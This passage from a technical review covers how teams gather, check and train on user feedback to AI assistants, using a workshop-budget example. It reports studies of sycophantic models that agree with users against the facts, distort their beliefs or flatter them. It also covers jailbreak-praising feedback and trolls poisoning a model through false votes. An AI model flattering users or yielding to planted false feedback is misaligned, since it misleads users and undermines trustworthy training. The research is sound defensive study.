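Jin and colleagues next tested whether the notes make better training material than the messages users send anyway. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies that users had complained about in their notes, showing it the relevant note each time. For comparison, GPT-5.4 also rewrote replies that had drawn a dissatisfied follow-up message, this time guided by that message. The team paired each rewrite with its original and trained one version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on each set of preference pairs. They trained a third version on message-guided rewrites from WildChat. GPT-4o then judged the models' answers on Arena-Hard, a general test of following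 instructions.

| Training | Preference pairs | Win rate, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.5% |
| WildChat, guided by messages | 1,000 | 41.5% |
| ThoughtTrace, guided by messages | 450 | 43.6% |
| ThoughtTrace, guided by notes | 1,000 | 48.1% |

The headline gain of 25.6 points is the difference between the last row and the first, which is a model with none of this extra training. Most of the gain has little to do with private notes, because the WildChat version gained 19 points without any. All three trained versions learned from text written by GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, which alone may explain a good part of their improvement. The experiment didn't include rewrites made without feedback, which would have shown how much.

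The fairer comparison is between the two ThoughtTrace versions, which differ by 4.5 points, though the version guided by notes had more than twice as many pairs. Jin and colleagues count the extra pairs as an advantage of the notes, since both sets came from the same 1,985 conversations. This is reasonable, because a team wants to find as many complaints as it can. But the result doesn't show that a model learns more from one note than from one message. Arena-Hard also doesn't test whether the models stopped doing what the participants had complained about.

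Asking for notes may have produced some of the complaints. Participants read in the instructions that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes, and the reaction box was for explaining where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people who expect to explain themselves may form clearer or more extreme opinions, and they treat the notes as thoughts "as reported". This flaw is tolerable for a team looking for breakdowns, but it makes the notes a poor measure of how often ordinary users are unhappy.

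### What consent to obtain

A rating without its transcript reveals little about the user, but it is almost useless for training because nobody can tell what it refers to. Including the transcript makes the rating useful but also exposes whatever the user typed, which in a joint task often includes other people's details. The workshop user can give permission to use her own words, but nobody has asked her 12 colleagues for permission.

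One solution is to ask in stages. Anthropic sometimes asks users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, how a session is going and records only the rating. It may then ask separately to look at the transcript, which users can refuse even if they gave a rating. A third question, about training, would also be sensible, since someone may be happy for an engineer to investigate a fault but not for a model to be trained on the conversation.

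A request for permission should also state how much of the conversation it covers. When users of Anthropic's consumer products allow training, the data may include the entire related conversation, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*. Jin and colleagues published their participants' conversations and trained models on them. They had promised participants anonymity and the right to withdraw, but the consent text they reproduce doesn't mention either use.

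The terms on which users share feedback also change. In August 2025, Anthropic promised in *Data usage* to keep feedback transcripts from Claude Code for only 30 days and not to train generative models on them. By May 2026, the company kept transcripts sent through the product's feedback command for five years and said it might use the feedback to improve its products and services. A team that pools reports from several years therefore has to store each report with the terms the user accepted.

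### A report form for the workshop budget

The form below opens when the user complains at turn 6. Several of its fields adapt questions that Shao and colleagues asked their labelling model. Here the user answers the questions only she can answer, and a program or a reviewer answers the rest.

| Field | Who fills it in | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | User | "The total is more than twice what I have." |
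| Where did you notice? | User, by clicking on a reply | Turn 5 |
| What were you trying to do? | User | A one-day workshop for 12 people, for at most €1,500 |
| What did the assistant assume? | Program drafts, user corrects | 40 guests. *Wrong: 12* |
| Where did the problem start? | Program suggests, reviewer confirms | Turn 2, when the assistant first used the 40 |
| What should it have done? | User | "Asked how many people were coming and what I could spend." |
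| Would a short question have avoided this? | User | Yes |
| Source | Reviewer | Both: she left out the numbers, and the assistant guessed |
| User's response | Program | Complaint at turn 6 |
| Outcome | Reviewer, after the conversation ends | Open |
| How the report came about | Program | The form opened after a complaint |
| Permission | User | Staff may read turns 1–6: yes. Training: yes. Terms: version and date |

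An unpaid user shouldn't have to answer all of these questions at once. The first and fourth rows matter most, and the form must also include the permission row. The team could put the other questions to a sample of users or to a panel. Users should write their complaint before they see any assumptions, because a user who reads a plausible explanation first may agree with it.

The fourth row is the hardest to build. A model's list of its own assumptions may be incomplete or wrong, although a reviewer can check this one because €1,200 at €30 a head means 40 guests. The form also needs a separate place for the spending limit. If it recorded only that 12 people were coming, and the assistant kept the €900 hall, the total would still be €1,840.

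## Finding complaints that users make within the conversation

The workshop user may ignore the report form, but the log already contains her complaint from turn 6. Messages like hers are far more common than clicks on feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used the company's programming assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, whereas a language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. Users clicked "dislike" 65 times, but they repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times.

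Users who click to give feedback are self-selected, like those who fill in forms. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses conversations with Claude, they may click mostly when a reply was notably helpful or bad.

Searching the logs takes no extra effort from users. The difficulty lies in telling a complaint from an ordinary next message.

### Five kinds of feedback

Several later studies use the feedback categories that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) set out in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. One of the three researchers labelled conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. Of the 223 conversations left after filtering, 77 contained a total of 101 instances of feedback. The examples below are what the workshop user might have written.

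| Category | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I meant, what would lunch cost for my team?" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, there are 12 of us, not 40." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Does the €1,200 include drinks?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

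A correction is the most useful of these for training because the user states what to change, while "That's incorrect" only marks the reply as bad. A rephrased request is hard to spot because it looks like a new request unless one reads the earlier one. Requests for clarification are the most doubtful category. The question about drinks might mean that the answer left out something it should have covered, or only that the user thought of drinks.

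### How a team searches its logs

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Give a labelling model the whole conversation, along with definitions and examples of the categories.
2. Have it label every user message after the first, either with a category or as "no feedback". (The first message can't contain feedback because the assistant hasn't replied yet.)
3. Have people label a random sample of the same conversations without seeing the model's labels.
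4. Compare the two sets of labels.

The comparison gives the model's precision, which is the share of flagged messages that contain feedback, and its recall, which is the share of messages with feedback that it flagged. Measuring recall requires people to read unflagged messages too, which is tedious, and some studies skip it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues built their first detector with the open model Mixtral 8x7B. It flagged 134 messages in their hand-labelled conversations, of which 58 were correct, for a precision of 43% and a recall of about 58%. When the category also had to be right, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%. They still ran it on the rest of the collection and extracted 173,859 instances. They consider many of the false alarms debatable. In one, a user who had asked a model how it works then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?"

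Liu and colleagues set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 on the full set of categories. They report that more than half of user messages in later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

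GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did badly on these conversations, with 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. The counts behind these figures imply that 67% of the messages contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have given higher precision.

The published results are also hard to reconcile. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 41.6% when it only had to detect whether a message contained feedback, but 55.4% when it also had to class the feedback as positive or negative. Merging the positive and negative labels can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so accuracy on the first, easier task should be at least as high. The second set of results also implies that only about a quarter of messages contained feedback, and gives a precision of 29.9% and a recall of 58.2% for negative feedback. Both sets of results show weak detection, but neither can safely be used to predict how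 well a detector would work on another team's logs.

### What 10,000 conversations would yield

Suppose a team has 10,000 conversations, and 3,000 of them contain one complaint each. With a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9%, the sums are:

- complaints found: 3,000 × 0.359 = 1,077
- complaints missed: 3,000 − 1,077 = 1,923
- all flagged messages: 1,077 / 0.611 ≈ 1,763
- wrongly flagged messages: 1,763 − 1,077 = 686

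With the figures for negative feedback alone, the team would find 1,746 complaints, miss 1,254, and have to sort out about 4,090 wrongly flagged messages.

Even the 686 is probably too low, because precision depends on how common complaints are. If the 10,000 conversations contain 20,000 user messages after the opening ones, the 3,000 complaints make up 15% of those messages, compared with 67% in the test. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 47% of the test messages that had no feedback. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 7,900 of the other 17,000 messages, and precision would drop to 12%. A team should measure precision on a sample where complaints are as common as they are in its own conversations.

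### Newer detectors

Detectors have improved since then, although differences in categories and data rule out an exact comparison. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an open model, Qwen3-30B, to label 489,283 user replies from WildChat and a similar collection called ShareChat. They separated checking, as in "What is your source?", from challenging, where the user disputes or corrects the answer. A reviewer read 200 flagged replies of each kind and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. Both figures are far better than 61.1%, but they depend on one person's judgment. That person read only flagged replies, so the review doesn't show how many complaints the model missed. Among replies to a claim or recommendation that users could check, 28.7% checked or challenged it.

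The best evidence on overall accuracy comes from *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 messages whose labels two people had agreed on. GPT-5.4 distinguished complaints from ordinary messages with 83% accuracy, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B managed 79%. The team used the smaller model for the full collection because each label requires reading the whole session up to that point, which is expensive. The two people agreed on 94% of messages when they worked independently, so the models still have room to improve.

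Some messages would be hard for any of these detectors to classify. A user might ask for vegetarian catering and later ask for the price of a chicken buffet without mentioning the change. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), language models often labelled such contradictions as normal dialogue.

Correctly detected feedback can also be a matter of taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. This counts as a correction, but a model should not learn from it to give everyone vegan recipes. They had a second model judge whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it decided that 47.9% of it should. A human reviewer checked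 a sample of these judgments and agreed with 86% of them.

### How developers push back against coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands, so their users have more to object to than a wrong sentence. Baumann and colleagues sort the objections, which they call pushback, into three types:

- **Correction:** the user supplies missing information or redirects the work ("you changed the wrong file").
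- **Rejection:** the user refuses or reverses the work without saying what would be better ("undo that").
- **Failure report:** the user says that the result doesn't work ("same error, try again").

In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back in about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5%. One user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

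The 46% overstates how often the agent was at fault. The labelling instructions count a change of requirements as a correction, so a user who says "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as pushing back even if the agent did exactly what they asked. Under the instructions, the model should also lean towards labelling a message as pushback when it is unsure and the message contains words like "wrong" or "broken", which programmers often use about their own code. Nam and colleagues had a similar problem at Google, where their sentiment model mistook pasted error messages for anger. They fixed it by extracting the developer's own words and scoring only those. When people checked 50 messages that the final version had labelled negative, they agreed with 85% of the labels.

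The programmers in *SWE-chat* all chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. The tool saves a log only when the user commits code (records a change in the project), so sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely are missing. Programmers can also correct an agent without saying anything, by editing its code, and these edits are another possible source of training data.

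### Why praise is risky to train on

Users rarely praise the model, partly because satisfied users often just leave. Praise made up only 1.25% of user messages in the conversations used in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). This scarcity limits the use of what seems like the simplest signal, since a team could train the model to produce more of whatever users thanked it for.

Users' praise can reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random from each of their two collections, then ran an automatic toxicity detector on them. In both collections, the requests that led to praise scored as slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests it could have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many were jailbreaks,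 which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and the praise encouraged the model to continue.

Liu and colleagues don't say how many of the praised replies were of this kind, and the difference in toxicity was small. LMSYS-Chat-1M also comes from a site where people test models, which probably attracts more jailbreaking than an ordinary product would. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had slightly higher average quality than the rest. A team could therefore keep some praise, but it should check the request as well as the praise. Liu and colleagues concentrated on negative feedback in their training experiments with rewritten replies.

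Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group, and the rate was about the same whether or not users complained, so users were not objecting mainly to refusals.

### Hanging up, asking for a human and saying nothing

Some users show displeasure by hanging up or asking for a human, both of which counted as breakdowns in the customer-service calls that Ghassel and colleagues used. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, consider labels based on such actions too noisy, because callers may hang up for unrelated reasons or stay on the line while frustrated. They had three people read 555 conversations with a working system that booked appointments and transferred callers. About a third contained frustration, although the readers agreed only moderately on which ones (kappa 0.48).

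The company's existing detector looked for insults, swear words and other openly negative terms. Every conversation it flagged had a frustrated user, but it caught only 1% of such conversations. GPT-4o, reading the whole conversation, caught 96% with a precision of 74%. At those rates, it would find 2,880 complaints in the 10,000 conversations above, miss 120 and raise about 1,010 false alarms.

GPT-4o detected frustration much better when it had the earlier turns. On a score that combines precision and recall for both frustrated and calm conversations, it got 0.86 with the full conversation and 0.67 with only the caller's last message. Callers used about three words per turn, so their frustration showed mostly in having to repeat themselves. In one conversation, the agent just offered the next free slot to a caller who could only come after 6 p.m. because of work. But repetition also caused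 false alarms, since someone who turns down five appointment times in a row may only be busy.

In a text chat, timing can play a similar role. Hong and colleagues flag a reply as skimmed if the user's next message arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the reply. A 100-character reply counts as skimmed if the user answers in under 15 seconds. They chose these limits by looking at what users did before clicking "dislike". In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read replies. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, a modest gain given that tracking gaze meant pointing a webcam at the user.

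Many users give no sign when a conversation fails. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 WildChat conversations. It judged that 62,557 contained a failure, and that in 79% of these the user never indicated a problem. The failure was clearly visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. The most common pattern, which they call the walkaway, is a conversation that ends abruptly and without explanation.

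In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no opportunity to complain in the chat. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%, compared with 79% overall. The labels are also uncertain, because they rest on agreement between AI models and because a user who gives up and leaves looks the same in the log as one who leaves satisfied.

A team could instead ask a model to predict displeasure from the reply. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models this way, without showing them the user's next message. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the replies that users had liked but only 61.5% of those they had disliked.

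## Checking how far a report can be trusted

The complaint at turn 6 of the workshop conversation is honest and concerns a real failure, but it will still mislead a team that corrects the turn it refers to. Other reports are false or express one person's taste. A collection of reports can also mislead, because some users complain far more than others, and some failures draw no complaint or are even praised. These faults show up differently in the data, so they need different checks.

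### False and malicious reports

Some people try to teach chatbots bad behaviour on purpose. After Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public, Ju, Xu and colleagues (*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, 2022) had paid workers assess messages people had sent it. The workers judged 31% of the messages poor, for example because they were off topic or made no sense, and 42% of the poor ones were rude or inappropriate.

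To test defences, the researchers built a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which they knew who was lying. Invented users labelled real messages as safe or unsafe. Half were helpers, who always labelled correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main experiment. A small classifier trained on 200 of these labels, about ten per user, had an error rate of 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

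For every filter, the team first splits the labels into several parts, trains a model on all but one part, and has it predict the labels in the remaining part. A label that differs from the prediction is suspicious. The team can then drop suspicious labels individually, drop all labels from users who have too many suspicious ones, or do both.

| Filter | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with "gaslight" trolls |
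|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 12% | 28% |
| Drop exactly the bad labels | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter works best against ordinary trolls because they repeatedly give bad labels. One odd label may be a mistake, but six odd labels out of ten suggest a troll. The filter also removes a lot of good data, since only 54% of the labels it removed were bad.

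Gaslight trolls send only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to classify, and mark them all as safe. Every filter in the table did more harm than good against these trolls, and Ju and colleagues left the problem unsolved.

They also tried the approach on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, where considering the sender's other messages again helped identify the bad ones. These messages had no ratings, so this did not test whether the approach could catch false reports. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) then trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on the public's conversations and feedback, using techniques meant to learn from helpful users and ignore the rest. People preferred it to BlenderBot 3, and it gave safer replies in difficult conversations. False feedback is still a danger, however, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues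 (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis*. They found that a single ordinary user's votes could plant false claims in a model that everyone else then uses.

These filters work poorly for joint tasks because they treat disagreement with a model as a sign of lying. That is reasonable when a model can judge the message from its text, but a user who reports a real failure is usually disagreeing with a model. Nothing in the first five turns of the workshop conversation suggests that the €3,100 is wrong, so a filter given only those turns might well discard the complaint. A better guide is the share of the user's earlier reports that proved correct when somebody checked them. New users have no earlier reports, so someone has to check theirs individually.

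### How many reports are true?

Honest users also report good replies by mistake, and because good replies are so common, these mistakes add up. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's turns fail, and that users report 5% of the failed turns and 0.5% of the good ones. These figures are invented. In 100,000 turns, they give:

| | Failed turns | Good turns | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
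| All turns | 10,000 | 90,000 | |
| One person reports the turn | 500 | 450 | 500 / 950 ≈ 53% |
| Two people independently report it | 25 | 2.25 | 25 / 27.25 ≈ 92% |

Users are ten times as likely to report a failed turn as a good one, so each independent report multiplies the odds of failure by ten. The odds rise from 1:9 before any report to 10:9 after one and 100:9 after two.

Requiring a second report means the team learns about only 25 of the 10,000 failures. Most conversations also have only one user, so the second report would have to come from someone who got the same reply to the same request. Paying a reviewer to read every reported turn is usually better. If the reviewer confirms 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, the team keeps 400 true reports and 45 false ones. That is 90% precision, with sixteen times as many failures to learn from as when a second report is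 required.

Both calculations assume that reports are independent among good turns and among failed turns, so that one person's report does not make a second person's more likely. The assumption fails if two people share a mistaken belief, both dislike long answers, or have agreed to sabotage the system. Suppose that once one person has wrongly reported a good turn, the chance that the second does too is 10% instead of 0.5%. There are then 45 false pairs, and only 25 of the 70 double reports (36%) are true, which is a lower share than for single reports. For the same reason, a thumbs-down and an angry message from one user should count as one report.

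The share of reports that are true also falls as the model improves. If 2% of turns fail and users behave as before, there are 100 true reports and 490 false ones, so 17% are true. A team that has had some success training on raw reports can't assume it will continue.

### Matters of taste

A model can learn the wrong lesson even from a true report, as with the user who wanted the pasta recipe to be vegan. To identify such cases, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, check whether each complaint was relevant to other users with the same question. Complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or crucial missing information counted as relevant. Purely subjective complaints, such as "Make it shorter", and those specific to one user's situation did not.

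The model judged 47.9% of the complaints relevant. A human annotator then reviewed 165 of its verdicts, upholding 86.1% and rejecting 7.3%. The remaining 6.7% concerned subjects the annotator didn't know well enough to judge. The annotator could see the model's reasoning, which may have made agreement more likely. The 7.3% also combines two kinds of mistake. Rejecting a valid complaint loses one example, whereas accepting one that is a matter of taste can make the answer worse for everyone else.

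The workshop complaint would probably fail this check, since "more than twice what I have" depends on what this user has. But its lesson is general, because anyone who asks for a catering price without saying how many people are coming would be better off if the assistant asked than if it guessed 40. The team should therefore work out what the assistant ought to have done before asking whether doing so would help other people.

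Complaints that fail the check for good reason are still useful for personalisation. An assistant can remember, with the user's permission, that they eat vegan food or want short answers.

### People who report and people who don't

Even if every report were true and relevant to everyone, the reports together could still misrepresent where the model fails. Meta AI users give a "love" reaction to only about 0.1% of messages and rarely reward a refusal, even a correct one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025).

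Some kinds of work also produce more complaints than others. Potts and Sudhof found that failures that users openly complained about were most over-represented in software development, where many users are experts who can spot a mistake and are willing to object. Creative writing had more than its share of what they call silent mismatches, in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's but the result is plausible enough that the user doesn't mention it. Liu and colleagues found that in LMSYS-Chat-1M, both praise and complaints tended to follow less specific requests.

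The people who send reports can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* examines more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions grew over that period. The researchers could not tell whether such conversations had become more common or whether different people were leaving ratings. They also point out that if better models make fewer basic errors, users will complain less about those errors, and other problems will make up a larger share of the feedback. A change in what users report is therefore weak evidence of a change in how the model fails.

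Suppose an assistant fails 1,000 programmers and 1,000 event planners, and 10% of the programmers report it but only 1% of the planners do. The team receives 100 reports about code and 10 about events. The team could count each planner's report ten times, but then a troll's report would also count ten times. Collecting more reports from planners is safer. To discover the imbalance, the team needs to review a random sample of conversations, whether or not the user complained.

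### Failures that users miss

If the workshop user had had €5,000 to spend, she might have thanked the assistant for the €3,100 budget and ordered lunch for 40, and she would have appeared satisfied in the log.

In what Potts and Sudhof call a confidence trap, an assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. To test whether newer models still fail invisibly, they had four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 one-message WildChat conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible. That last result is not very informative because these conversations end with the assistant's reply, so the user has no chance to object.

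The labels for what went wrong are more informative. The comparison here is between the original replies and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Problem | Original replies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without clarifying | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Made a silent assumption | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Delivered too much | 17.2% | 27.9% |

The mistake at turn 2 has become less common, but it is still common enough to matter. (Language models assigned all of these labels.)

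*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can miss a failure even while they work on the task. In its experiment, 24 students with little experience of machine learning debugged two faulty models, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students spent about 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other, and their results were significantly worse. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more agreeable. Some attributed the difference to their own questions, and people who blame themselves are unlikely to file a report.

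The students did feel that they had made more progress with the chatbot that corrected them. The study was small and compared many ratings, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, it suggests that a form should ask how the work turned out as well as how good the assistant was.

### Failures that users like

Sycophancy is harder to correct with ratings, because users often enjoy it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

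In a newer experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared ratings with accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions for several personas. An "objective" persona had to put accuracy first while staying respectful, a strongly sycophantic one had to agree with the user even against the facts, and a baseline had no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the sycophant 8.7%.

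Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. They rated the objective persona 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the sycophant. The objective persona also scored lower on satisfaction than every other persona. The sycophant's ratings did not differ significantly from the baseline's.

These results show that a good rating is very weak evidence that an assistant will stick to a correct answer under pressure. They do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer. Their instructions also changed both the tone and the amount of agreement, so participants may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

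Users also like flattery only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people found replies warmest when they were supportive but balanced, and in most conditions they found more flattering replies less warm. Ratings may therefore reveal the crudest sycophancy but not the milder kind.

People may also change their minds after acting on advice. Anthropic found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations in which Claude might have distorted their beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by declaring a partner "toxic" or writing a confrontational message to send. The share was below average when users showed signs of having adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own or taken an action they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had written. But users who had come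 to hold false beliefs, and appeared to act on them, still rated the conversations favourably.

The researchers compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time. Regret was often one of the signs they used to identify the second group, so the selection method partly accounts for that group's lower ratings. The findings still support asking for feedback again later. The workshop user could say much more about the budget after paying the caterer than at turn 5. Asking later won't help users who still believe something false, so someone also has to check a sample of highly rated replies against the facts.

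### Reports that name the wrong turn

Even a careful user tends to report the turn where the damage became visible, which is turn 5 in the workshop conversation. Ratings have the same weakness, since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on Claude.ai applies to the whole conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) adds that users often don't give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and react to the final answer instead. If the assistant had asked for the headcount at turn 2, the user would probably have given it no credit for the question.

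One sign of this fault is a reported reply that contains no error, given what came before it. Another is a large number of complaints about totals, summaries and finished files, where earlier mistakes accumulate. Shao and colleagues found that breakdowns arise from compounding failures by both the user and the model, so a complaint does not prove that the model was solely at fault.

A reviewer can test a suspected turn by correcting it and working out what would have followed. In the workshop budget, this gives:

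| What the reviewer corrects | New total | Within €1,500? |
|---|---|---|
| The sum at turn 5 | €3,100 (nothing to correct) | No |
| The headcount at turn 2 | €1,840 | No |
| The headcount, and the hall at turn 3 | €1,190 | Yes |

The false headcount accounts for €1,260 of the overspend, but the plan would still have been €340 over the limit because the assistant suggested a €900 hall without knowing what the user could afford. Training the model only to ask about guests would have fixed most of this failure without teaching it to ask about the budget.

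The test is easy here because checking a budget takes only simple arithmetic. In other tasks, a different reply at turn 2 would have changed what the user wrote at turn 3, and the reviewer would have to guess how. Reviewers can use automatic tracing to find likely turns, but a person should confirm the result, because the best method from Morosini and colleagues still missed the turn in about a quarter of failed conversations.

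### A checking procedure

A team can check its reports in this order:

1. **Check the permission and the source.** Leave out reports that the user has not allowed for training. Merge repeated signals from one person about the same problem, and discard reports from accounts whose earlier reports mostly proved false.
2. **Check the claim.** Redo the sum, run the code or look up the fact. Accept what users say about their own situation unless it conflicts with something they said before. Discard claims that prove false, and send those that the reviewer can't judge to an expert. Disagreement with a model is not enough reason to discard a report.
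3. **Find the turn.** Work backwards from the complaint to the first reply that would have had to be different, and check whether correcting it is enough.
4. **Check who would benefit.** Write down what the assistant should have done at that turn. If it would help most people with the same request, the case can go into training. If it would help only this user, keep it for personalisation.
5. **Look for what is missing.** Compare the accepted cases with a random sample of all conversations. Add the failures that reviewers find there, including those that users missed or praised.

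Applied to five messages that an event planner might send, the procedure gives these results:

| Message | What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "This is more than twice what I have." | The total is right for 40 guests, but only 12 are coming | Train, with corrections at turns 2 and 3 |
| "You added that up wrong." | The sum is correct | Discard |
| "No tables, please. I'm on my phone." | True, but specific to this user | Keep for personalisation |
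| "We don't need insurance for that." | The answer depends on local law | Send to an expert |
| "Perfect, thank you!" | Nobody has confirmed the headcount | Don't train on it until someone has |

The team should also have an expert check a random sample of the discarded reports now and then. If many turn out to be valid, the reviewers may be rejecting complaints because the assistant's answer sounded right to them too.

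## Turning reports into training data and model updates

After the checks, the workshop team has a complaint it believes, two turns to correct and a fair idea of what the assistant should have done. The team must now turn this into training examples, and the available methods differ in how much of the report they use. Some need only a good or bad rating, others need a rewritten reply, and one gives the model the user's own words. Researchers have tested these methods on different models and benchmarks, so the results below show whether each one works but not which is best.

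### Training on good or bad alone

A thumbs-down rates one reply, so it can't form a preference pair on its own. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from single replies, each labelled good or bad. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

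For each reply, the training program computes how far its probability has moved since training began:

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under a frozen copy of the original model)

Training then tries to make the following loss small:

- for a good reply: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]
- for a bad reply: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

Here σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−a), the same function that turned score differences into probabilities in the reward model. The reference point z estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the original. β, often 0.1, sets how quickly the benefit of further movement levels off. λ_D and λ_U are the weights of good and bad replies, respectively.

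Suppose the team labels the €1,200 reply at turn 2 as bad and sets both weights to 1. At the start, r and z are 0 and the loss is 0.5. If training lowers r to −10 while z stays at 0, the loss falls to 0.27. For a reply of 50 tokens, this makes each token about 18% less likely on average. But the formula doesn't specify what should replace the reply. The model might learn to ask for the number of guests, or it might assume 30 guests instead of 40.

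Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three public preference datasets. They used the original pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), the pair-based method described below, and the same replies split into good and bad for KTO. With GPT-4 as judge, KTO matched or beat DPO at every size. Another model's accuracy on a set of maths problems was 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It was still 50.0% when KTO used only one reply from each pair.

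KTO also works on imbalanced data, which matters because users complain far more than they praise. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO outperformed its DPO counterpart even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good replies and gave the rest more weight to compensate. They recommend keeping the total weight of good replies between 1 and 1.5 times that of bad ones. A team with 2,000 confirmed complaints and 200 confirmed good replies would set λ_U, the weight of each bad reply, to 1 and λ_D, the weight of each good reply, to between 10 and 15.

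In these experiments, a reply was labeled "bad" because it was the worse of two, not because a user had reported a breakdown. The results show that the method can learn without pairs, but they don't test whether thumbs-down clicks are informative enough.

KTO offers some protection against mistaken labels. An example has the most influence on the model when r equals z, and its influence shrinks as r moves away in either direction. With β at 0.1, an example keeps less than 3% of its initial influence if the rest of the data has moved its r 50 units in the wrong direction. A stray false report therefore tends to lose influence during training, but a true report of an unusual failure does too, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

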